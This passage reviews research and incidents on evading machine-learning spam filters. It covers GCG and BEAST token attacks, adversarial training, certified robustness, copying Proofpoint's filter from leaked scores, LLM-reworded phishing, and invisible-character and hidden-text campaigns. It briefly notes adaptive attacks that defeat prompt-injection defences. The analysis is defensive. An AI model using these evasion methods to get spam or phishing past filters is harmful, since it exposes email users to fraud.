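Toth and colleagues tested how well a newer language model detects spam when the wording changes. They labelled 3,300 real emails as phishing, other spam or legitimate, and had a language model write six versions of each. The versions varied in length and in whether they named a real or an invented organisation, but kept the purpose of the original. The detectors were Qwen-2.5-72B, an open model from 2024, and Google's much newer Gemini 3.1 Pro.

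Qwen was less accurate on the rewritten emails than on the originals, while Gemini was up to two percentage points more accurate. Given only the subject and body, Qwen labelled 1,190 phishing emails legitimate and Gemini only 33. Adding the sender, links and names of attachments reduced these numbers to 882 and 13. With these details, Gemini labelled all seven versions legitimate for only one phishing email. The researchers found that the original was a genuine inquiry from a scientist, mislabelled as phishing in an older collection.

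The rewriting wasn't designed to fool either detector, and it removed formatting faults that may have made the originals harder to read. A spammer who tried several versions and kept the most successful would probably evade detection more often. Still, Gemini's results suggest that a simple rewrite, which can defeat a classifier that relies on familiar words, is much less effective against a recent language model.

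Gemini did far worse on spam that wasn't phishing, labeling only 28.7% of these messages correctly and calling most of the rest legitimate. Qwen labeled 25.1% correctly. With the extra details, the figures fell to 24.7% for Gemini and 19.1% for Qwen. Toth and colleagues attribute this to the thin boundary between wanted and unwanted advertising. Often the only difference is whether the recipient asked for it, and the text of the message may not show that. A spammer whose loan offer reads like ordinary marketing may therefore get it past such a detector without disguising it.

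## Experiments on model size, adversarial training and robustness guarantees

Gemini 3.1 Pro coped far better with reworded phishing than Qwen-2.5-72B, but the two models differ in too many ways to tell whether size matters. In *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2025) tested size more directly by attacking small and large models within each of two families. The families were Pythia, ten research models from 2023 trained on the same text, and the more capable Qwen2.5, in sizes up to 14 billion parameters.

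The researchers turned each model into a classifier by replacing its output layer and fine-tuning it on 20,000 labelled examples. One of their six classification tasks was sorting Enron mail into spam and ham. Even the smallest Pythia classifier, with 7.6 million parameters, classified at least 98.0% of unaltered messages correctly. The largest, with 11.6 billion, classified at least 99.0% correctly, and the smallest and largest Qwen2.5 classifiers both reached at least 99.5%. Judging by these figures alone, a developer would have little reason to pay for a large model.

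### Searching for a few extra tokens

The attacks add a short string of tokens to the end of a message without changing the rest. They resemble good-word attacks, except that a program chooses the tokens for each message and the string is often gibberish.

GCG (greedy coordinate gradient), the stronger attack, is white-box and starts with ten arbitrary tokens. Much like HotFlip, it uses the gradient to estimate which replacements would do most to change the verdict. It shortlists 256 tokens for each of the ten positions, which gives 2,560 possible replacements. It then tries 128 of these on the classifier, keeps the best one and repeats the process.

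BEAST needs only the classifier's scores. It uses beam search to build a string of 25 tokens from left to right. At each step, a small language model generates seven possible next tokens for each of the seven best beginnings so far, and BEAST keeps the best seven of the 49 results.

Because a language model proposes the tokens, BEAST's additions are hard to detect by looking for improbable text. Howe and colleagues measured perplexity over every stretch of ten tokens in 21 emails and chatbot conversations. BEAST raised the average perplexity in nine texts. It raised the highest perplexity in only two, because most of the texts already contained strings at least as improbable. A filter that blocked improbable text would therefore miss many attacks or block a lot of legitimate mail.

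The success rates in these experiments include ham that the classifier marked as spam, so they aren't the share of spam that got through.

### The effects of size and computing power

Larger classifiers were harder to fool on film reviews, where ten rounds of GCG succeeded almost every time against the smallest Pythia classifier and less than 20% of the time against the largest. On spam, however, the attack succeeded more often against a Pythia classifier with 6.7 billion parameters than against one with 123.7 million. Among the Qwen2.5 classifiers, size made no clear difference on spam. A provider therefore can't assume that a larger model will be harder to fool.

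The attacker's computing power had a much more regular effect. Howe and colleagues described it with the formula

ρ / (1 − ρ) = c κᵃ

where ρ is the success rate, κ is the compute (the number of arithmetic operations) spent on each message, and c and a are constants that depend on the classifier and the attack. The left side is the odds of success. If a is 1, doubling the compute doubles the odds, which raises a success rate of 1% to about 2%, or one of 50% to 67%. A classifier that withstands ten rounds of an attack may therefore fail after a hundred, and a success rate means little unless the researchers also report how long the attack ran.

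An attack on a Pythia spam classifier succeeded half the time when it used one millionth of the compute used in the model's original training. For the largest Pythia model, that is about 2 × 10¹⁶ operations, which one data-centre graphics processor could do in a few minutes. A spammer could easily afford this, but getting the necessary access to a large provider's model would be harder.

### Training on attacked messages

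Lowd and Meek's filters recovered from the good-word attack after training on disguised spam. Adversarial training applies the same idea before spammers have attacked. The developer attacks the classifier and trains it on the results with their correct labels. Howe and colleagues repeated these steps:

1. Attack 200 training messages with GCG, using the current version of the classifier as the target, and add the results to a pool of attacked messages.
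2. Draw 1,000 messages from the pool and the unaltered training data. At most 800 come from the pool, with a preference for recent attacks and for those that the classifier gets most wrong.
3. Train the classifier on these 1,000 messages, then return to the first step with a stronger attack. GCG ran for about eight rounds per message at the beginning and 64 at the end.

Suppose GCG finds ten tokens that get the loan message accepted. Training the classifier on the message with those tokens, labelled as spam, makes them less useful to an attacker. GCG then searches for other tokens that fool the updated classifier, so the developer keeps finding new weaknesses to train against.

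On several tasks, five rounds of adversarial training cut GCG's success rate from over 90% to below 20%, and further training brought it below 5% for models of every size. Larger models needed fewer attacked examples to reach a given level of resistance, but they used more compute overall because each example took more compute to produce and learn from.

With this training, accuracy on unaltered messages stayed the same or improved. But the researchers measured accuracy on only 500 messages, so a single error changed it by 0.2 percentage points. The test could easily miss a rise in false positives from 0.1% to 0.3%, which would triple the amount of legitimate mail lost.

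Salman and colleagues used adversarial training on a BERT classifier for text messages, adding disguised versions of 10% of the spam in the training set. The classifier became much more resistant and kept both its false positive rate and its share of missed spam below 5%. A 5% limit on false positives would be far too lenient for email, because it would allow the filter to lose one legitimate message in 20.

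### Attacks the training didn't include

Adversarial training is most useful if it also protects against attacks the developer hasn't thought of. Training against GCG protected models of every size against BEAST. But training against a weaker attack, which tries random tokens, only reduced GCG's success rate on small models from above 95% to below 75%, and it helped larger models less.

The position of the added tokens also mattered. In the attacked training messages, they were always at the end. When GCG inserted them 90% of the way through an Enron message instead, the larger Pythia classifiers kept most of their resistance, while the smaller ones improved more slowly or stopped improving. When GCG inserted them at the beginning, training didn't reliably protect a model of any size, though the researchers ran this test only once because of its cost. A spammer can put extra text anywhere,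 so a developer would have to train on many positions, and even that wouldn't cover rewording or misspelling.

### When both sides spend more

Howe and colleagues also compared how quickly costs rise for the two sides. In their plot for spam, the horizontal axis shows the compute the developer spends on adversarial training. The vertical axis shows the compute an attacker then needs per message to succeed 2% of the time. Both axes are logarithmic, so a straight line with slope s means that

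attack compute = constant × (training compute)ˢ

At a slope of 1, doubling the training compute would double the compute an attacker needs. The slope was below 1 for every size of Pythia model, so the attacker's compute rose more slowly than the developer's. With a slope of 0.5, for example, the developer would have to use 100 times as much compute to make an attack require ten times as much. The slopes were even lower when the attack differed from the one used in training.

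Even when the slope is below 1, the attacker may need more compute in total than the developer. On spam, adversarial training with 0.001% of the compute used for Pythia's original training reduced an attack's success rate from 50% to below 10%. This training took as much compute as ten such attacks, each on a single message. The developer trains the model once to protect all incoming mail, while the attacker must run the attack again for each new message, though not for each copy of it.

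In the plot, the lines for larger models lie higher and further to the left, so at the same training compute, a larger model takes more compute to attack. The paper extrapolates from these measurements that, if the trend continued, attacking a sufficiently large model with enough adversarial training would eventually take more compute than defending it.

That prediction extends a trend among Pythia models of up to 11.6 billion parameters, and new methods could change it. The researchers note that finding attacked examples with less compute might favour the developer, but a more efficient attack than GCG would favour spammers. A provider would also have to run the larger model on all its mail, and the plot doesn't include the compute for that.

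### Retraining on attacks found in incoming mail

Developers can't anticipate every attack, but a filter in use receives real ones. *Introducing Adaptive Continuous Adversarial Training (ACAT) to Enhance ML Robustness* (elShehaby, Kotha and Matrawy, 2024) proposes using a second classifier to detect altered messages and then training the spam classifier on them. The second classifier can run after messages are delivered, so it doesn't delay them.

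The researchers trained a second classifier to detect messages altered to fool the first, an LSTM that classified 98.07% of unaltered Enron mail correctly. They used 505 messages that TextFooler had altered to fool the LSTM. In testing, the second classifier recognised all the altered messages but also mistook 7% of the unaltered ones for attacks. It may do worse on new mail. The researchers duplicated some messages to balance the data and seem to have set aside the test messages only afterwards, so copies of the same message could have been in both the training and test data.

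On a mixture of altered and unaltered messages, the spam classifier's accuracy was 69.7% before retraining. The researchers then compared two methods of retraining it in three sessions:

| Method | Accuracy on the mixture after three sessions | Accuracy on the original training mail |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 96.4% | Fell from 99.55% to as low as 97.81% |
| Elastic weight consolidation | 88.0% | Stayed at about 99.55% |

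Fine-tuning made the classifier forget some of its earlier training. Elastic weight consolidation limits this by penalising changes to the weights that mattered most in that training, but here it also limited what the classifier learned about the attacks. elShehaby and colleagues call the difference between the methods on the mixture insignificant because the confidence intervals mostly overlap, but the standard deviations they report, from five runs each, give intervals that don't overlap. The choice of method would therefore matter to a provider, and since most mail is unaltered, even a small loss of accuracy on it could outweigh the gain against attacks.

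TextFooler generated all the altered messages to fool the classifier as it was before retraining. The experiment shows that the classifier learned to recognise those alterations, but a spammer could run TextFooler again on the retrained version, and the researchers didn't test that. Training on incoming mail also lets attackers try to poison the training data, so a provider would need to exclude from training any messages that make the classifier worse.

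### A guarantee that can be calculated

Certified robustness is a proof that no change within a defined set can alter how the classifier labels a particular message. *CERT-ED* (Huang, Marchant and colleagues, 2024) defines the set as every version of the message at most r edits away, where an edit adds, removes or replaces one word. Some earlier guarantees covered only replacements, so they no longer applied if a spammer added a single word.

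CERT-ED makes many copies of a message and deletes each word in each copy with a probability of, say, 90%. A classifier trained on such fragments labels every copy, and the most common label becomes the verdict. This technique, known as randomised smoothing, makes the verdict stable because any one word is missing from most copies.

Suppose that 95% of the copies of a long loan message get the verdict spam and 5% get ham. A spammer now replaces r words. The chance that a copy contains none of the replacements is 0.9ʳ, and the verdicts on those copies can't have changed. In the worst case, all the other copies that used to count as spam now count as ham:

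- With five replacements, 59.0% of the copies contain none of them. At most 41.0% of the copies can change sides, which leaves at least 54.0% for spam, and spam still wins.
- With six replacements, 53.1% of the copies contain none of them. Up to 46.9% can change sides, so spam could fall to 48.1% and lose.

The classifier's verdict on this message is therefore safe against any five replacements, whatever the new words are. The general formula, which also covers added and removed words, is

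r = log_p [(2 + μ′ − μ) / 2], rounded down

where p is the probability of deleting a word, μ is the winning class's share of the votes and μ′ is the other class's share. For the loan message, this is the logarithm of 0.55 to the base 0.9, or 5.67, which rounds down to 5. Even a unanimous vote would give only 6.58, so with 90% deletion no message can have a guarantee of more than six edits. Deleting 95% of the words raises the limit to 13 but leaves the classifier with even less to read.

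The filter has to estimate the vote shares from a sample, so the proof is statistical. Huang and colleagues used 4,000 copies for each guarantee and a confidence level of 95%.

### What the guarantee costs

Spam was recognisable from very small fragments. SpamAssassin messages average 228 words, so a deletion rate of 90% leaves about 23. CERT-ED still classified 97.81% of the messages correctly, compared with 98.02% for the same kind of model, RoBERTa, without smoothing. The median guarantee was six edits, the highest possible.

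A fixed deletion rate suits some messages better than others. At 90%, a 20-word message shrinks to about two words, while a 1,000-word message still has about 100, more than the classifier needs. Huang, Ohrimenko and colleagues (2025), in *AdaptDel*, made the rate depend on the length of the message. Their most effective version, AdaptDel+, raised the average guarantee on SpamAssassin's mail from 5.0 to 12.4 edits and lowered accuracy to 96.93%. (The results table labels these rows as business reviews, but the figures match the paper's other results for SpamAssassin.)

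Each certified verdict took 5,000 runs of the classifier. AdaptDel+ needed 1.9 seconds per message on a powerful graphics processor, and CERT-ED needed 3.3 seconds. At AdaptDel+'s speed, one processor would take about three weeks to certify a million messages. A provider that wanted only the verdict could use far fewer runs, but it would then have a weaker guarantee or none.

Smoothing also held up well against ordinary attacks. The table shows each classifier's accuracy after attacks on 200 SpamAssassin messages. Before the attacks, every classifier was between 96% and 97.5% accurate. FreeLB is a form of adversarial training that slightly changes the numbers representing the words instead of the words themselves.

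| Attack | FreeLB | CERT-ED | AdaptDel |
|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler (replaces words) | 51.0% | 95.0% | 94.0% |
| BERT-Attack (replaces words) | 57.5% | 94.5% | 94.0% |
| DeepWordBug (misspells words) | 79.5% | 94.5% | 94.5% |
| BAE-I (edits that include adding words) | 96.0% | 95.0% | 94.5% |
| CLARE (edits that include adding words) | 96.0% | 95.0% | 93.5% |

FreeLB had not trained on messages altered by these programs, so adversarial training aimed at TextFooler might have done better against it. The comparison also favours smoothing because the researchers stopped each attack after 3,000 queries or two hours and counted unfinished attacks as failures. The smoothed classifier answered slowly because it judged 100 copies for every query, so an attack may have run out of time before it found a disguise that worked.

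### Why spammers can step outside the set

A spammer has no reason to stop at six or twelve edits, since the disguised message needn't resemble the original. Lowd and Meek's best good-word attack on naive Bayes added 29 words, and a language model can reword the whole message. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that attackers may make many edits.

Other kinds of guarantee also cover only a defined set of changes, and spammers can make changes outside that set. For example, *CluCERT* (2025) describes its method as suited to changes in a few words. The method masks words at random and replaces them with others of similar meaning before taking a vote.

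The guarantee doesn't apply to a message outside the set, but the classifier may still catch it. A guarantee also makes a verdict stable without making it correct. If a smoothed classifier mistakes a new loan offer for ham, it can certify that mistake as firmly as a correct verdict.

### Testing with an attacker who knows the defence

Many tests of classifiers use changes chosen in advance. *Evasion Attacks* (2026), for example, reports an experiment with DistilBERT on a collection of 5,574 text messages. The researchers applied a short, fixed sequence of small changes to some of the spam and recorded the spam probability after each one. They describe this as a controlled evaluation of robustness, not a study of automated attacks. It can show whether the classifier tolerates a few typical alterations, but not what happens when a spammer sees that one has failed and tries another.

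That difference can reverse the result of a test. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and Sitawarin (2025) examined 12 published defences for language models, including some against prompt injection. None withstood strong attacks designed with the defence in mind. In one comparison, human attackers succeeded in every scenario, while a fixed set of attacks succeeded in none.

The usual reason for assuming an informed attacker is Kerckhoffs's principle, that a system should remain secure even if everything about it is public. *Adversarially Robust Detection of Harmful Online Content* (2025) adds the practical reason that the code of many detectors is already public and attackers can infer or steal the rest. SpamAssassin and Rspamd, for example, are open source.

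One objection to white-box tests is that they overstate what most spammers can do, because most spammers know much less about a large provider's filter than the attacker in the test does. But results against an uninformed attacker are reliable only while the filter stays secret, and a spammer who learns how it works can sell that knowledge or use it on millions of messages. Providers can reasonably run both kinds of test, as long as they don't treat success against an uninformed attacker as evidence that the filter would stop an informed one.

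Some recent studies do test defences this way, though not on spam filters. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) re-tests published defences for language models using an attacker who knows each one, and identifies the one defence for which the researchers lacked the resources to build such an attack. *Composable Trust for Language Models* (2026) reports a more encouraging result for a defence against prompt injection. The defence stopped 94% of a fixed set of attacks and became only modestly weaker when another language model adapted its attacks to it. The adaptive test used only 30 scenarios, however, and even a defence that stopped all 30 could have a true failure rate of about 10%.

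By this standard, GCG was a harder test of adversarial training than TextFooler was of smoothing, because GCG used the trained classifier's own gradients. TextFooler concentrates on the few words that matter most, which is a poor way to attack a classifier that deletes 90% of the words from each copy of a message before classifying it. An attacker who knew about the deletion could scatter good words through the whole message. With 30 good words, about 96% of the copies would contain at least one, although one might not be enough to change how a copy is classified.

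## Tests against spam filters in operation

The experiments on adversarial training and smoothing attacked a classifier in isolation. A test on a working filter measures whether a message reaches the inbox, which also depends on the sender's reputation, the links and the provider's real thresholds. The classifier in a working filter has learned from the provider's own recent mail, which outside researchers can't get.

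Testing a spam filter in operation means giving up a lot of control. Like a spammer, the tester usually sees only the filter's overall verdict. The provider may change the filter's rules during the test, and nobody can repeat the test later on the same version. Samples tend to be small because each test message can damage the sender's reputation. A test account has no regular correspondents and no record of what its owner opens or reports, so a filter that relies on user behaviour has less information than it would in a real mailbox.

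Comparing messages that differ in only one respect can help show why a filter treats them differently. *Revisiting Email Spoofing Attacks* (2018) describes tests of forged sender addresses on 35 email services. The researchers ran their own mail server, opened accounts at the services and looked for conditions that let forged mail reach the inbox. Someone testing wording could likewise send the original and altered messages from the same server to similar accounts. If only the altered message reaches the inbox, the wording is the likely reason.

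### Copying a filter from its scores

Proofpoint sells email filters to organisations. Its Email Protection product wrote spam scores into each message's headers, the technical lines that mail programs normally hide. Outsiders weren't supposed to see these scores. But if someone wrote to an address that didn't exist, the customer's mail server could return the message to the sender with the scores still in it.

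Security researchers Pearce and Landers (2019) used exposed scores to copy part of Proofpoint's email filter, in a project known as Proof Pudding. In *Proofpoint Functional Extraction*, they describe their code as a way to steal scored data and build a "copy-cat model". MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems, lists the steps. The researchers sent many emails through the filter and collected the scores. They picked one score that usually ran from 1 to 999, with higher values for safer messages, and trained a neural network to predict it from the words in a message. They then searched this substitute model for words that raised or lowered the score, and used what they found in a good-word attack, writing messages that scored well on the real product.

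An attacker who can see a filter's scores can measure the effect of each word. Suppose a naive Bayes filter gives the loan message a score of 4.61, which falls to 2.82 after the spammer adds "meeting". That word contributes exactly −1.79. If the filter returned only verdicts and accepted only scores of 0 or below, it would label both versions "spam", and the spammer would learn much less. With scores, the attacker also doesn't need to search for messages close to the threshold.

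NIST's *CVE-2019-20634 Detail* (2020) records the problem in the US government's database of security flaws. Proofpoint accepted in its *Response to CVE-2019-20634* (2020) that all versions of Email Protection were affected, but rated the severity at 3.7 out of 10. It said that the copied score was an interim one that the product didn't use directly to block spam, and that the company updated its spam rules every five minutes. It added that the vast majority of customers also used a newer engine, which updated its scoring in real time and separately for each recipient.

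A message can get a better score and still not be delivered. MITRE ATLAS describes the filter as bypassed, while NIST refers only to better scores obtained "with a goal of delivering malicious emails". Neither the steps listed in ATLAS nor Proofpoint's response includes a count of delivered messages. The case is therefore good evidence that outsiders could copy a commercial scoring model, but weaker evidence that they could get much spam past the whole product.

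Proofpoint's argument about frequent updates is less convincing than its argument about the newer engine. Adding new rules every five minutes doesn't necessarily change how the older engine weighs ordinary words. Scoring each recipient separately is a bigger obstacle for attackers, since what they learn from mail to a nonexistent address may not apply to a real person's mailbox.

Proofpoint advised customers to reject mail to nonexistent recipients before it reached the servers behind the filter. It also said they could remove the score header without making the product less effective. Hiding detailed scores from outsiders is an easy precaution for other filters too. Attackers can still copy a filter by training a substitute on its verdicts, as Vorobeychik and Li's theory predicts, but they will usually need to send more messages, which the provider is more likely to notice.

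### Reworded phishing sent to Gmail and Proofpoint

In *Next-Generation Phishing*, Afane, Wei and colleagues (2024) tested whether rewording phishing emails gets them past filters in operation. They took 600 phishing and 600 legitimate emails from the Nazario collection, and 400 of each from a collection of "Nigerian" fraud letters, which typically offer large sums of money. They had GPT-4o reword the subject and body of each phishing email. One prompt told it to remove common signs of fraud, such as urgency, but keep the email's request for information. Another also included three examples of emails rewritten to get past filters.

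The researchers sent the emails to Gmail accounts and recorded whether each one went to the inbox or the spam folder. They also recorded which emails Proofpoint quarantined and which SpamAssassin flagged. For comparison, they tested three standalone classifiers.

The column headings in their results appear to be wrong, much like those in Hotoğlu and colleagues' paper. Only the phishing emails were reworded, so the results for legitimate mail should be the same in every condition. The columns that stay the same are the ones headed true positives and false positives, and they add up to the number of legitimate emails. The other two columns must therefore describe the phishing. On that reading, the filters missed the following numbers of phishing emails:

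| Filter or classifier | Nazario, of 600: original / prompt only / prompt with examples | Fraud letters, of 400: original / prompt only / prompt with examples |
|---|---|---|
| Gmail | 11 / 41 / 117 | 4 / 49 / 51 |
| Proofpoint | 8 / 46 / 95 | 1 / 27 / 24 |
| SpamAssassin | 24 / 55 / 135 | 4 / 43 / 60 |
| Naive Bayes | 33 / 82 / 182 | 12 / 51 / 64 |
| Support vector machine | 45 / 67 / 179 | 10 / 57 / 82 |
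| Logistic regression | 31 / 85 / 140 | 7 / 65 / 73 |

In the worst case for each filter, Gmail's detection rate fell from 98.2% to 80.5%, Proofpoint's from 98.7% to 84.2% and SpamAssassin's from 96.0% to 77.5%. (The paper gives 83.0% for Gmail after rewording, but that figure comes from the mislabelled columns.) Examples helped a great deal with the Nazario emails but made little difference to how many fraud letters got past Gmail and Proofpoint.

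Rewording the emails hurt complete filters nearly as much as a lone classifier, even though a complete filter should lose less when only the wording changes. With the Nazario emails, the most effective rewording made Gmail miss 106 more messages than before, Proofpoint 87 and SpamAssassin 111, compared with 109 for logistic regression. The filters' other stages may have had little evidence to use. The emails came from researchers rather than from servers with a record of sending spam, and Afane and colleagues don't say whether the links in them worked.

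Some of the drop may also have occurred because rewording stopped filters from matching the emails to known spam, rather than because it changed suspicious words. The original emails came from existing collections, so a filter that compares new mail with known spam might have recognised them. Avoiding a match would also help a spammer who reuses an old text, but not one who writes a new message.

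The results for legitimate mail show how artificial the test conditions were. Gmail sent 27 of the 600 legitimate Nazario emails (4.5%) to the spam folder, and Proofpoint quarantined about 7%. No provider could lose that much of its users' mail. The messages were old newsletters and online discussions sent to accounts set up for the test, so the filters may have flagged them for reasons that wouldn't apply in a normal mailbox. The increase in missed phishing is therefore more informative than the detection rates. The results also date from 2024, the year Google announced a new language model for Gmail that the test may not have included.

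### Independent tests on real spam

More recent figures for working filters come from Virus Bulletin, which compares competing products by sending them the same stream of mail. Răileanu and Luca (2026), in *VBSpam email security comparative review*, report a test that ran for 16 days in May 2026 with 97,781 spam messages, 1,177 legitimate emails and 53 newsletters. The products received the mail in real time and could read the original sender's internet address, so they could check its reputation. The spam contained whatever disguises spammers were already using. Nobody altered it for the test, and no spammer was adapting messages to these particular products.

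Nine of the 11 products in the published results caught between 99.385% and 99.988% of the spam and blocked none of the 1,177 legitimate emails. That sample is too small to show that false positives are very rare, since a filter that loses one legitimate message in 400 would have about a 5% chance of losing none of them. Another product, a paid version of Rspamd, caught 92.960%.

The open-source version of Rspamd caught 68.013% of the spam and wrongly blocked 39 legitimate emails (3.31%). A year earlier, in Virus Bulletin's *VBSpam email security comparative review* (2025), it had caught 91.003% with 0.16% false positives. Răileanu and Luca don't explain the change. The spam was different, and the filter's version or settings may have been too, so a single test doesn't reliably predict how a filter will perform the next year.

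The published results may also make the industry's filters look better than they are, because half of the products took part privately and their results were not released. Neither Gmail nor Outlook is on the published list.

The messages that Răileanu and Luca single out as difficult didn't rely on odd characters or lists of good words. One was a warning about a suspended domain, sent through the notification system of Jira, a widely used program for handling support requests. It carried a valid DKIM signature from Jira's owner, Atlassian. Another was a fake purchase order from what looked like a hijacked business account at Microsoft 365. It passed SPF, DKIM and DMARC, its text was short and businesslike, and the harmful link was inside an attached Word document. Microsoft had written a spam rating of 1 into the headers, a sign of low suspicion. (This also means that recipients can still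 see a rating from Microsoft's filter, though a much coarser one than Proofpoint's.)

### From a fooled classifier to delivered mail

In a hypothetical example, spammers send 100,000 messages, and the filter stages that don't depend on wording stop 95% of them. The text classifier judges the remaining 5,000, so a text attack can affect the delivery of only those messages.

| | Normally | Under attack |
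|---|---|---|
| Spam sent | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| Left after the other stages | 5,000 | 5,000 |
| Share of these that the classifier misses | 1% | 60% |
| Spam delivered | 50 | 3,000 |

The attack multiplies deliveries by 60, but the filter blocks 97% of the spam. A laboratory test of the classifier would show that 60% of the altered messages get past it, while a delivery test would show that 3% arrive. A small delivery test could easily miss the problem, because there is a 54% chance that the filter will block all the messages in a test of 20.

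Multiplying the two rates assumes that the stages fail independently. This holds only if the spam that passes the other stages is no harder for the classifier to catch than other spam, and changing the text does not affect the other stages.

Real spam can easily break the first condition, because a spammer who takes the trouble to get a clean domain may also write plausible text. The purchase order sent through Microsoft 365, for example, combined clean credentials with unremarkable text. Suppose 10,000 of the 100,000 messages come from such spammers. The other stages let 4,000 of these through, and the classifier misses 5.5% of them. The other stages let through 1,000 of the remaining 90,000 messages, and the classifier misses 0.5% of them. Overall, the other stages still stop 95% of the spam and the classifier still misses 1%, but the filter now delivers 220 + 5 = 225 spam messages on a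 normal day instead of 50.

An attack can also change how many messages the other stages stop. If strange characters in the altered text lead them to stop 98% of the 100,000 messages instead of 95%, only 2,000 reach the classifier and 1,200 reach the inbox. In a filter that adds up points, such as SpamAssassin, an attack can instead let more spam through, because some of the 95,000 blocked messages may have reached the spam threshold only with the text score included. If that is true of 1,900 of them and the attack works on 60%, another 1,140 reach the inbox. These figures count messages at delivery, before users report the spam and the filter removes copies or learns the new wording.

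### Claims of blocking more than 99.9%

Google has used the figure of 99.9% for several different measures. In *Gmail's protections are strong and effective* (2025), Google says that Gmail blocks more than 99.9% of "phishing and malware attempts". Google's *Email that keeps your private information safe* also includes spam in the claim, and a Google security white paper refers to "threats". ITPro's *Google claims to block 99.9% of phishing attacks using machine learning* reported an older claim of over 99.9% accuracy, made when spam was 50–70% of the mail Gmail received. If 60% of the mail is spam and every error is a missed spam message, 99.9% accuracy means that the filter catches 99.83% of spam.

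A percentage also doesn't show how much spam gets through. Google says Gmail blocks nearly 10 million spam messages a minute. If that is 99.9% of the spam sent to Gmail, about 10,000 messages a minute still get through, or about 14 million a day.

Google calculates its figure itself. A provider can count a missed message only if it learns of it later, for example from a user's report, so spam that nobody recognises may be counted as legitimate mail. Google's 2025 statement, issued to deny rumours of a major Gmail security warning, does not describe how the figure was measured or mention any outside check. Hotoğlu and colleagues cite a similar figure of 99.9% for Yahoo. Such figures are plausible for ordinary spam, since seven of the 11 products in the May 2026 test caught more than 99.9%, but that test does not verify the figures for Gmail or Yahoo.

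Microsoft publishes comparisons of its own product with its competitors'. Microsoft (2026) counted the serious threats that each product missed per 1,000 users between February and April 2026, and reported that its own missed the fewest. For products that filter mail before it reaches the mailbox, a miss was any threat they didn't detect before delivery. A provider can't improve this rate by blocking more obvious spam, as it could with a blocking percentage. But users at different organisations attract different amounts of phishing, and Microsoft had a commercial interest in the result.

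Even a correct figure of 99.9% would be weak evidence of how well a filter handles evasion attacks, because most spam may not use them. In the illustration, suppose only 1,000 of the 100,000 messages carry the attack. The other stages let 50 of these through, and the classifier misses 30 of those 50. The remaining 99,000 messages add about 50 more, so the filter delivers about 80 and still blocks 99.92% of the spam. The attack has nevertheless raised the share of the spammer's messages that are delivered from 0.05% to 3%.

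## Evasion observed in live mail

To measure how much spam contains evasion attacks, researchers need real spam, but most of it passes through companies that sell filters and publish only what they choose to.

### Invisible characters in loan-themed phishing

In February 2026, spammers who sent phishing emails about business loans began to split words with Unicode's invisible tag characters. Microsoft (2026) discovered this through a rule it had written to find prompt injections spelled out in tag characters. The rule flagged any email that contained a tag character, which at first included mail with the English, Scottish and Welsh flag emoji. After Microsoft excluded those, most of the remaining matches came from security gateways, mailbox providers and people testing the technique.

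The rule matched about 21,000 messages on 8 February and more than 1.3 million on 9 February. The researchers looked at a sample and found that senders had put a single tag character inside words such as "funding". These words still looked normal to the recipient but could reach a classifier as unfamiliar tokens. The sample contained no hidden instructions.

About 96% of the messages the rule flagged came from senders with finance-themed domains. Microsoft counted 148 such domains on 9 February, and the 20 busiest had names made from 28 words, including "capital", "boost" and "funding". The busiest domain sent 30,442 messages that day, about 2% of the total, so blocking any one domain would have made little difference.

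The spammers sent the mail through ActiveCampaign, a legitimate marketing service with a good reputation, which helped the mail pass the filter's checks on the sender. The service also replaced the links in each message with links to its own tracking domains. About 92% of the mail in the two weeks measured came from one block of internet addresses, but legitimate newsletters came from the same block, so a filter couldn't safely reject everything from it. The spammers had therefore got around both the checks on the sender and the checks on the words.

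ActiveCampaign told Microsoft that its own moderation system classifies a message the same way with or without invisible characters. That consistency doesn't show that the classifications are correct, and the service still relayed more than a million of these messages on many weekdays.

The spammers sent almost nothing at weekends. Weekday volume was between 1 million and 2.37 million at first and fell by about 80% by late March. It dropped sharply after 15 May, though some messages with tag characters still appeared in June. These dates cover only the use of tag characters, as the same campaign had begun months earlier and continued after the spammers stopped using them.

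News reports disagree about the peak. TechRadar's *Hackers are using 'invisible' Unicode characters to sneak phishing lures into emails* gives more than 2.3 million messages a day, while The Indian Express' *What is ASCII smuggling, and how is it helping spammers bypass AI* (2026) gives 2.5 million, reached within four days. Microsoft's figure is 2.37 million, on 26 February. Its post also includes a chart that peaks at over 2.3 million on 11 February, but the chart covers only the week before and the week after the surge began. The 2.5 million figure isn't in the post, and TNW's *An AI hacking trick is now being used to split the word* traces it to the news site Ars Technica.

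Microsoft's *Trend-spotting email techniques* (2021) described several earlier campaigns in which attackers broke up keywords with invisible Unicode characters. The 2026 campaign stood out for its size and for using tag characters, which a filter might fail to remove even if it removes the more familiar zero-width space.

### How much of the campaign got through

Microsoft reports that over 99% of the messages were "flagged by layers that did not depend on catching the tag characters directly". These layers included sender reputation checks, link checks and machine-learning classifiers. Microsoft's filter can also convert a message to an image and read the visible words in it.

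This figure doesn't show how many messages were delivered. Microsoft may have caught some of the remaining messages, fewer than 1%, because of the tag characters and missed others. If it missed them all, up to about 23,700 messages would have got through on the busiest day. Microsoft also doesn't say when it flagged the messages, and its filter can remove mail after delivery, so recipients may have seen some of the flagged messages.

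Microsoft's figures show that its filter had plenty of other evidence against these messages, but not whether the tag characters helped them evade it. Working from the same post, TNW reported that the evasion failed, while The Indian Express described a surge in spam delivered to inboxes. The figures support neither claim. The campaign sent messages with and without the characters, so Microsoft could measure their effect by comparing how often it caught each kind, but it published no such comparison.

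The spammers' behaviour is also ambiguous. They may have given up tag characters because they noticed the trick had stopped working. Tag characters are so rare in ordinary mail that Microsoft treats them as a strong sign of abuse, which could make a disguised message easier to catch than an undisguised one. The spammers did keep using them for three months, but inserting invisible characters with a program takes so little effort that even a useless trick could last that long.

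All of this concerns one company's filter, and others may handle tag characters differently. Microsoft advises operators of other filters to test whether their software removes or flags the characters before it examines the text.

### Newsletters and novels that nobody sees

Spammers also hide whole passages, adding text that software reads but the recipient doesn't see. Security companies call this hidden text salting. When the added text resembles legitimate mail, the technique is a good-word attack without the main drawback of the 2000s version, which showed the recipient hundreds of irrelevant words at the end of the message.

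In May 2026, Sublime Security, which sells email filters, described attempts at evasion. IT Brew reports that one phishing email contained an Adidas newsletter and another a whole romance novel, both in type too small to read. Luke Wescott, an engineer at Sublime, had seen a few dozen different cases in the week of his interview. He thought the senders hoped to make an AI-based filter judge the email harmless, but added, "We did not see it work."

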